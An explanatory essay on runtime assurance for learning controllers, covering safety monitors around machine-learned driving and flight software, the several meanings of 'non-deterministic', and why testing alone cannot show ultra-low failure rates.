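# Can a deterministic monitor bound the behaviour of a learning controller?

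## The argument and the parts of a monitored system

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe while it operates. One component, the controller, chooses the machine's actions, such as how hard to brake, where to steer or how much thrust to apply. A second, much simpler one, the monitor, checks each requested action before it takes effect and substitutes a trusted action if the request would be dangerous. Engineers use the method in aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots, often under other names. It has drawn new attention because the usual ways of verifying software work badly on learning controllers, whose behaviour comes from fitting software to data or experience.

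The case for putting a monitor around a learning controller runs in four steps.

1. Learning systems are non-deterministic: the same situation need not produce the same behaviour twice.
2. Repeated tests therefore cannot verify them, since a pass today is no promise of a pass tomorrow.
3. A deterministic layer, one that gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same, should therefore enforce an *operating envelope*, the set of states in which the designers permit the system to be.
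4. That layer bounds the behaviour of the whole system, whatever the learned part does.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) make the strong claim in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a monitoring mechanism whose output is always verifiably safe guarantees safety for the entire system and for all time, regardless of the controller behind it. If that is right, an engineer can use almost any controller.

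### Koopman and Wagner's proposal

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research brought a version of this argument to the car industry at the SAE World Congress in April 2016. Their paper, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, starts from ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard, whose "V" process ties each type of testing to a requirement or design document. The paper identifies five ways self-driving cars strain that process: there is no driver to take over, the requirements are complex, some algorithms are non-deterministic, some learn inductively from examples, and the car has to keep functioning after a fault where an ordinary system could switch off.

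Non-determinism and learning are separate items on that list. Koopman and Wagner's example of a non-deterministic algorithm was a randomised path planner, which generates candidate routes at random, scores them and picks the best. A tester who controls the random number generator may be able to reproduce the planner's behaviour on the bench. In a complete vehicle, the outcome also depends on small differences in starting conditions, so repeating a test exactly can be essentially impossible. They reported that they needed significant effort to "trick" a robot into displaying a given behaviour at all.

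Their complaint about machine learning was different. The training data act as the requirements, so a tester has no written specification to trace a test back to. If a moderately rare case is missing from the data, the software may do something unexpected when that case occurs on the road. People also usually can't interpret the numerical weights inside the software. In the four-step argument, the word "non-deterministic" covers all of these problems.

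Koopman and Wagner proposed a *monitor/actuator pair*. An actuator is ordinarily a motor or a brake cylinder, but here it is the machine-learning software that drives the car. That software usually works but might sometimes be unsafe. Koopman and Wagner therefore allocated every safety requirement to the monitor, which contains no machine learning. Engineers build the monitor with the traditional methods for highly critical code. It enforces a safety envelope and triggers a shutdown if it detects an unsafe output or state. A mistake by the learned software then becomes what they called a drivability problem. The car may drive badly or stop for no good reason, but it should not hurt anyone.

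Koopman and Wagner's working example was an over-speed shutdown on an unmanned vehicle called the APD. It shows why a developer would write safety requirements separately, as envelopes. Nobody has managed to write down in full what driving well requires, which is why developers turn to learning, but a speed limit can be stated in one line and checked by comparing it with a speedometer reading. Most hazards are harder to define than excess speed, and Koopman and Wagner warned that designers "need to be clever" in defining what safe means. They added that an explicit definition of "safe" has the side benefit of giving testers a pass/fail criterion.

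A shutdown leaves a moving car with nothing driving it. One proposed solution is a "safing mission", such as pulling to the side of the road or stopping in lane, much as an airliner in trouble diverts to the nearest airport. The mission lasts only a few seconds, so there is little time for anything else to fail, and it can run on far simpler software than normal driving.

Koopman and Wagner's claims were more cautious than the four-step version of the argument. They wrote that certifying the high-level autonomy itself remained a significant challenge, and that arranging the system so that existing software safety methods apply "seems within reach". In a blog post about their talk, Koopman wrote that testing alone will probably not be enough and that some clever architecture will probably be needed as well.

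Commercial products now use the same arrangement. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end AI system for the core driving, with a parallel "classical" safety system that adds redundancy and guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* gives NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's list of the parts, which includes a "policy and safety evaluator" as well as the classical tools.

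### The parts, in a car approaching a wall

Picture a car rolling towards a wall, with software working the pedals.

The car, including its tyres, brakes and weight, is the *plant*, the physical system under control. The *state* is the set of quantities that determine what the plant can do next, which here are the distance to the wall and the speed. Distance alone is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but is certain to hit it. The controller is the software that picks, many times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake. The operating envelope is every state in which the car has not touched the wall.

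The monitor receives the state and the requested action and checks whether the car could still stop in time after taking that action. If it could, the monitor passes the request on unchanged. If not, the monitor blocks the request and the *fallback* takes over, which here means full braking. Hobbs and colleagues call the controller the primary controller and the fallback the backup controller, but the roles are the same.

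The monitor's calculation does not depend on how the controller arrived at its request, and this accounts for most of the design's appeal. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. A developer can therefore retrain a neural network every week without having to verify the monitor again.

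The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to predict the aircraft's path, but it did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

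### Frozen controllers and controllers still learning

"Learning system" is an ambiguous phrase. Developers finish training a *frozen* controller before they install it, and its software does not change in use. A controller that is *still learning* continues to change in service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps learning in flight. Developers can put a learned system through safety assurance as part of its design, and they must repeat the process for every retrained version. They cannot qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA made this kind of assurance a lower priority and expected it to stay at the research stage for more than three years.

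Standards bodies have set the same limit. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing the standard, were aiming in August 2025 to publish it in June 2026.

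So the learning systems closest to certification in aviation no longer learn. This matters for the opening step of the argument, because the FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". Elsewhere in the same roadmap it refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", where stochastic means that outputs are drawn at random from a probability distribution. Both descriptions can be true only because "non-deterministic" has several senses. Which sense applies should make no difference to the monitor, provided its guarantee holds for any request, including requests from a controller that changed overnight.

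### What a safety case has to show

People often confuse three terms that recur in this field. Hobbs and colleagues define *verification* as determining whether a system meets its requirements, *validation* as assessing whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it, and *certification* as determining whether it conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class. Suppose the specification for the car says to brake 20 metres from the wall. Verification means checking that the car does so, validation means assessing whether 20 metres is enough on ice, and certification means determining whether the car satisfies the standard for cars like it.

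The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on airliner systems, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all airplanes of that type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

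The figure has a surprisingly homely origin. In the 1960s the British civil aviation authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10 percent of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, and then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions to share out that allowance:

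10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single failure condition, not for the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept the values because aircraft designed under them and the accompanying qualitative rules have proved acceptably safe in service. Much of that safety depends on the rules. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

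Design mistakes need different treatment. Engineers traditionally caught them by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. It considers exhaustive testing impossible or impractical for complex ones, so applicants may instead use *development assurance*, which means writing down every requirement, confirming that the set is complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets it. A learned controller disrupts this process because, in the FAA's account, the lowest-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself, perhaps a neural network with thousands of weights that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. The abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems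 with confidence.

A monitor offers a way around this. It is small and conventional and has written requirements, so engineers can apply established assurance methods to it. If it bounds the behaviour of the whole system, they can concentrate their strictest assurance on the monitor.

### Two halves

The four steps contain two claims, joined by a "therefore", and either can be true without the other. The claim about testing is that learning systems are non-deterministic, so repeated tests cannot verify them. The claim about enforcement is that a deterministic layer can keep such a system inside an envelope whatever the system does.

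Whether a monitor can bound a learned driver's behaviour does not depend on whether testing can establish that behaviour. Even if a thousand trials were enough to establish how the driver behaves, a monitor could still stop the car before the wall, just as one pulled up the F-16. If testing is hopeless, a monitor may fail too. The brakes may be too weak, the sensor may overestimate the distance to the wall, or the requirement may be something like "drive considerately", for which nobody can define an envelope. The testing claim can also be right for the wrong reason, because dangerous situations may be too rare to turn up in tests even when the controller is perfectly repeatable.

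The two claims also need different evidence. The claim about testing concerns what anyone can infer from a finite record of trials. The claim about enforcement depends on five premises: that the requirement is enforceable, that the monitor has the true state, that its model of the plant is right, that a safe action remains, and that the monitor itself works and the controller cannot bypass it. Although their guarantee is strong, Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

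The FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks three questions about it. Was the evaluation model designed correctly? How confident can anyone be that the secondary system guarantees safe performance? If it does, why is it only the backup? The last question is easy to answer for the car, because a car that always brakes would avoid the wall but never reach its destination. The other two are harder, and would be just as hard if the controller were deterministic.

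## What "non-deterministic" means when said of a learning system

The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms". Engineers use "non-deterministic" to mean at least six different things, most of which are not true of a frozen neural network.

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. It multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum, and repeats this through many layers until it reaches an output, such as a braking command. If the weights are fixed, the same image should in theory always give the same command, because the arithmetic is the same.

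If a learning controller gives different commands for the same image, something other than the image must have changed. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour. The same software can therefore be deterministic when all its inputs are listed and non-deterministic when some are left out.

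| What the speaker may mean | Is it true of a frozen network? | Can engineers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | No, though other software may choose at random among its outputs | Yes |
| Variation in execution | Not of the function, but sometimes of the computer running it | Largely, at some cost in speed |
| Randomness in training | No, because training is over | Yes, but there is little need once the weights are on file |
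| Continued learning | No | Yes, by freezing the network |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Often | Not by making the network repeatable |
| Inability to predict | Usually | Not by making the network repeatable |

### Random choice

Some controllers, such as chatbots and the randomised path planner that worried Koopman and Wagner, draw their actions at random. A language model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and separate software then draws one token according to those probabilities. The randomness comes from this draw, since the network's calculation is fixed.

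Computers usually make such draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a random-looking sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the output *Y* in two ways:

*Y* ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*)) and *Y* = *D*(*P*(· | *S*), *R*)

Here *S* is everything the model has to work from, *P* is the model's probabilities, *D* is the drawing procedure and *R* is the state of the random number generator. The left-hand expression describes a sample from a distribution. The right-hand expression is an ordinary function, and it applies once someone fixes *R*, the weights, the input text, the drawing procedure and the numerical environment. Engineers can also skip the draw by setting the *temperature* parameter to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

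### Variation in execution

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the answers should be identical. The best-known investigation of this is Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. (An LLM is a large language model, and inference means running a trained model.) He gave a version of the Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

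The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that selection.

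He found that the order of the sum changes because of *batching*. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. He also found that running a typical language model does not involve the race usually blamed, in which graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Given the full set of requests, the server is deterministic, but each user knows only their own request. Firesmith and Binder (2016), in *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, distinguish actual from apparent non-determinism and list hidden variables among the causes; in this case, the hidden variable is the other users' traffic.

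He rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new operations were slower, and a test job on a smaller model that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) instead keeps the faster operations and periodically replays recent tokens under fixed conditions to check them.

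These fixes have limits. He's method gives identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing the type or number of GPUs can change the answers. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues made the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, match bit for bit across three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but other parts of the model still lack that guarantee. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.

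Hidden inputs can be mundane. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so test runs that spanned two calendar days used different prompts. The resulting differences looked like hardware non-determinism until the team held the date constant.

A car that runs its own network on its own computer does not batch its requests with strangers' requests, so the main cause of He's 80 answers is absent. Cars do have the older problem of timing. Several programs run side by side, and the planner may read the list of obstacles just before or just after the camera software updates it. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, warn that unconstrained interactions between concurrent programs admit non-determinism and make the software harder to test rigorously. In an earlier paper, *The Past, Present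 and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee presents two projects as evidence that engineers can build deterministic timing into such systems in practice. Conventional software has the same timing problem, so it is a poor reason to single out learning.

### Training and continued learning

Training usually starts from random weights and runs through the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data normally produce two different networks. The order in which parallel calculations finish can also make the results differ. Horace He names one common training operation, the backward pass of FlashAttention, where preventing this variation slows the computation significantly.

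Randomness in training does not make the installed controller vary. The developer keeps one set of weights, the testers test that set, and the car runs it. The randomness matters only when the developer retrains, and the FAA's roadmap already calls for repeating the safety assurance then.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile". Freezing the network prevents this adaptation, but a controller that is still learning can also be deterministic in the strict sense. Its weights are part of its internal state, and if its update rule involves no random draws, the same starting weights and the same history lead to the same new weights.

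### Sensitivity and inability to predict

Extreme sensitivity to the input is one of two things people call non-determinism that remain after a system's learned parameters are frozen. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, treat it separately from randomised planning. They describe vision systems that miss objects because of slight haze or defocus, and software that may detect a pedestrian in one image but miss the same pedestrian in another that looks identical to a person.

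A network that gives different outputs for different images is still deterministic in the strict sense, though it may not look that way to a passenger. A camera almost never delivers exactly the same pixels twice, so a car that drives at the same wall on two mornings may brake on one and not the other, even though its software is repeatable. Developers can reduce this sensitivity to small changes in the image, for instance by training on degraded images, but fixing seeds and rounding does not reduce it.

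"Non-deterministic" can also mean unpredictable. Dahbura coins the word "undeterminism" in discussing this sense in *Undeterminism and the AI Uncertainty Principle*. He argues that the problems people give to machine learning are so complex that nobody can know in all cases what the software will do, and that a system cannot have both certainty and machine learning. The first claim seems right. Anyone can find out what a frozen network does with a particular image by running it, but they learn little about what it will do with images nobody has tried. The second claim depends on what one wants to be certain of. A safety engineer doesn't have to know which action a controller will take if every action available to it is safe.

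### The formal sense

*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) calls a system non-deterministic if it can evolve to different future states from the same present state and the same input. This formal definition does not involve probability. A stochastic model assigns a probability to each successor state, whereas a non-deterministic model in this sense only specifies which successors are possible.

Engineers often put this kind of non-determinism into a model on purpose. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a car whose controller decides when to accelerate from the distance, speed limit, gear, engine speed and passenger comfort. An engineer could model all of that, but it may be better to write only that the car either accelerates or brakes, and to prove that it is safe in both cases. The vaguer model is easier to verify, and the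 proof covers any controller that chooses between the two, including a neural network. A frozen network may therefore be deterministic and still appear in a safety proof as a non-deterministic choice.

### A repeatable network and a random planner

Suppose that the car approaching the wall uses a frozen network to determine from the camera image when to brake. Its engineers have removed every source of variation, so a given image always produces the same command. Given one image of the wall, the network brakes on all of a thousand repeats. With a few pixels changed, it treats the wall as open road and accelerates, also on all of a thousand repeats.

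This network is as deterministic as software can be, but nobody has verified it. The second thousand runs would have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to try that image. Repeating the original test gives no new information after the first run, because the answer cannot change. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, so testing them all is impossible.

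Now replace the network with a planner that picks its action at random once a second. The car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and full braking takes 5 metres per second off its speed every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

The planner may brake fully, hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 metres per second per second. Accelerating is the worst case. In one second the car covers 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second, and it then needs another 14.4 metres to stop. The total is 25.4 metres, so the car can still stop 4.6 metres short of the wall. Holding speed for that second and then braking takes 20 metres, and braking at once takes 10.

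All three options are safe, so the planner can draw any of them. If it accelerates, 19 metres remain. Another second at constant speed followed by full braking would take 26.4 metres, so that option is ruled out, as is accelerating again, which leaves only full braking. Because the planner draws only from options that pass this check, no sequence of draws can put the car into the wall, provided the brakes perform as the model assumes.

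Platzer's logic has a rule for this kind of reasoning:

[α ∪ β]*P* ↔ [α]*P* ∧ [β]*P*

*P* holds after every run of a program that does either α or β exactly when it holds after every run of α and after every run of β. This rule doesn't depend on the odds of each choice, so the proof would still hold if the random number generator were biased or an adversary made the choices.

A railway-signal engineer who commented on Koopman's post compared making non-deterministic systems safe to making Russian roulette safe "short of removing the bullet". The comparison fits many randomised systems, but not this planner, because its check rules out the dangerous outcomes.

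Determinism is not sufficient for verification, because the network is repeatable but unsafe. It is also not necessary, because the planner is provably safe even though its behaviour varies between runs. Verification requires an argument that covers every input and every choice the system can make.

### Why reproducibility still matters

Repeatability is very useful to engineers even if it proves nothing about safety. Firesmith and Binder point out that when developers wrongly assume determinism, the resulting bugs tend to be rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce, localise and diagnose. Cooper and colleagues add that software teams rerun old tests after every change, and need identical outputs to tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise.

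Randomness also makes individual tests harder to interpret. Koopman, Kane and Black observe that a car may avoid hitting a pedestrian only because its randomised planner happened to pick a path around them. Since many paths would be acceptable, testers need a rule for judging whichever one the planner picks, and that rule itself becomes safety-critical.

The need to reproduce a system's behaviour is greatest after an accident. Investigators want to feed the recorded camera images back into the software, watch it make the same mistake, and check whether a proposed repair prevents it. To do this, they need the original weights and software version, the timing of the messages between programs, and suitable hardware.

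Most of this is a reason to keep good records. A randomised planner that logs its seed can be as easy to replay as one that makes no random choices, so designers can often have both randomness and reproducibility. Hydari and Iqbal caution that a seed does not fix what happens in the outside world, so the log must also include the sensor data. With such a log, investigators could find the image on which the frozen network failed to brake. They could retrain the network on that image and confirm that the car now stops, but they would still not know how many similar images make it accelerate.

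## Why repeated tests cannot show that a learning controller is safe

Testers would have to try many different images to learn how many make that network accelerate. Running the same image again would not help. People call both "repeated testing", but they support different conclusions.

Repeating one test does give more information about the pass rate if the system is stochastic. Suppose a planner that picks its actions at random, with no safety check on them, approaches the same wall at the same speed 1,000 times and stops on 980 of those runs. Its pass rate in that situation is probably about 98 percent. The testers still don't know how often it would stop in fog or at twice the speed.

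Sampling means drawing a new situation for each test, ideally so that each kind of situation comes up as often as it will in service. If the controller passes every test, the results support a claim about untested situations, much as an opinion poll supports a claim about a whole population. That claim limits how often failures happen but does not identify the situations in which they happen. The problem is that sampling requires a large number of tests.

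### The 3/n bound

Suppose a car fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and that its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it drives for *n* hours without failing is

e^(−λ*n*)

A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

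e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the car's failure rate is three failures per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A car with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95 percent chance of failing during the test. This does not mean that the tested car has a 95 percent chance of being at least that safe.

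Demonstrating the FAA's one-in-a-billion rate by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure. One vehicle running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a test fleet of 100 would need about 3,400.

Koopman and Wagner imagined a fleet of one million cars, each driven for an hour a day. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the fleet would have one about every 1,000 days. That is a reasonable level of safety to ask for, but to demonstrate it, the whole fleet would have to drive for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a catastrophic failure.

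The test is also hard to pass. A car that exactly meets the target has only a 5 percent chance of completing three billion hours without a failure, and a car ten times safer than the target would still fail the test about one time in four.

### Estimates for aircraft and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a standard ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. The expected wait for the first failure was 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is too little data to judge the software reliably. To keep the chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one within reasonable limits, the test had to run until the third failure, which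 would take an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a *prior*, a statement of what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is

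*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first have run a billion without failure. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, estimates that feasible flight testing is limited to about 100,000 hours, while all airplanes of one type fly about a billion hours over their operational life. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, failure-free flight tests alone would give the type about a one in 10,000 chance of completing that operational life without failure.

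Road safety has a more lenient benchmark, the record of human drivers. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel before their rates could be compared with these. The times in the table assume a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

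| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 12.5 years (275 million miles) | 2 months (3.9 million miles) | 1 month (1.6 million miles) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 400 years (8.8 billion miles) | 5.7 years (125 million miles) | 2.3 years (51 million miles) |
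| The rate is 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 500 years (11 billion miles) | 7.3 years (161 million miles) | 3 years (65 million miles) |

The top row follows from the 3/*n* bound, since three divided by 275 million miles is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The other rows allow for failures during the test and require many more miles. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, showing the difference in death rates would take 215 billion miles.

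On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones criticised the choice of 100 cars and called the 400-year figure "just silly". He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before anyone allows it. Both are right, because a large fleet can gather the evidence, but only by exposing the public to the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out.

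### When past hours stop counting

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on three assumptions that rarely hold on a road.

Repeated tests can show that a controller is safe in use only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product only in a particular environment, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. For example, a million hours without failure in dry weather are almost no evidence that a controller is safe on ice. The question is still a subject of research, as in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

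The derivation also assumes that failures are independent. If 10,000 cars with identical software each drive for an hour in the same fog, they may all miss the same wall. Their combined driving is then closer to one hour of evidence than to 10,000. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when one car drives along the same street every day.

Finally, the system must not change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that each software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate previous experience. Between weekly updates, the million-car fleet would collect seven million hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one per 2.3 million hours, more than 400 times the target rate.

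There is reason to throw away all the old evidence even when an update only repairs a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure that the repair had caused. Gaining that confidence is harder when a neural network is retrained, because training on one new image can change weights that affect the response to every other image.

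A controller that is still learning may change after every drive, so strictly speaking its developers never have more than one drive's worth of evidence about the current version. They could test the learning process instead, but each sample would then be a whole history of learning followed by a period of driving, and they would need a very large number of samples.

*Reliability growth models* are statistical methods for systems that change as engineers repair them. They use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied these models to 51 months of disengagements, when a human driver took over, from Waymo's tests on public roads. Waymo was updating its software during that period.

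Such models work for modest targets. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to a small experimental program and extended the trend to their aircraft target. To reach it, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the model's expected time to find the last one alone was about 340,000 years.

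Strigini concedes that it is normally wrong to assume that neither the system nor the world changes. He still thinks the calculation is useful, because evidence too weak to support a claim under these ideal conditions is certainly too weak under real ones.

### Deterministic software has the same limit

The derivation of 3/*n* doesn't depend on whether the controller is deterministic, and the classic results were about conventional software. Butler and Finelli observe that software doesn't wear out, and that in one sense it is either correct or incorrect. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random.

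One car might use a frozen network that always fails on certain rare images, which the car meets on average once in a million hours. Another might use a planner that has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a fatal action in any hour. On a test drive through fresh situations, both would show the same pattern of failures. Testers would need the same number of hours to bound either failure rate, and removing all randomness from the planner would not reduce that number.

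This is a serious objection to the opening of the four-step argument. Dangerous failures are so rare, and the possible situations so many, that no feasible test can establish the failure rate. That, rather than non-determinism, is why repeated tests can't verify a learning controller to aviation standards.

Determinism helps when a system has few enough inputs for engineers to test them all. A controller with no memory and ten on/off inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations. If it is deterministic, running each combination once shows how it will always respond, whereas a stochastic controller would need many runs of each. But a controller that takes in camera images has far too many possible inputs to test them all, even if it is deterministic.

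### Reading the program

Airliners fly with a lot of complex software, even though testing can't establish these rates for it. Their certification does not rest on tests alone. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft of DO-178B, the aviation software guidance, which concluded that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors did not give reliable enough results. The guidance therefore set no numerical requirement for software errors and prescribed good development practice.

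Conventional software has the practical advantage that engineers can read it. For example, a program might brake the car whenever the distance to the wall falls below speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) plus a margin. An engineer can check that rule against the physics and the written requirement. A few tests on either side of the threshold then support a conclusion about thousands of untested distances, because the same line of code handles them all.

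A learned controller has no such line and, as Koopman and Wagner noted, no written requirement to check it against. An engineer can't tell from its weights which images the network handles alike, so correct responses to two images are poor evidence about a third that looks similar. Formal verification of neural networks is one attempt to fill this gap by proving properties of the weights directly.

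The safety case for conventional software is also incomplete. Bridge builders can test a part under more stress than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under less. Littlewood and Strigini note that software generally has no equivalent of stress, since its failures come from particular combinations of events. They were also sceptical about arguments from good practice. If a development method has succeeded on all of its *n* previous projects, and nobody had any prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they still found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. Learning takes away the best argument engineers had, although that argument was already incomplete.

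### Reducing the hours

Testing is adequate when the required failure rate is lenient. Kalra and Paddock's table shows that 100 cars could demonstrate a human-level crash rate in a month, if they had no crashes. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act). By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

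Systems that rarely receive inputs are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to about 16 months. This exception is little help for a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second, or for a car that uses a camera to monitor the road.

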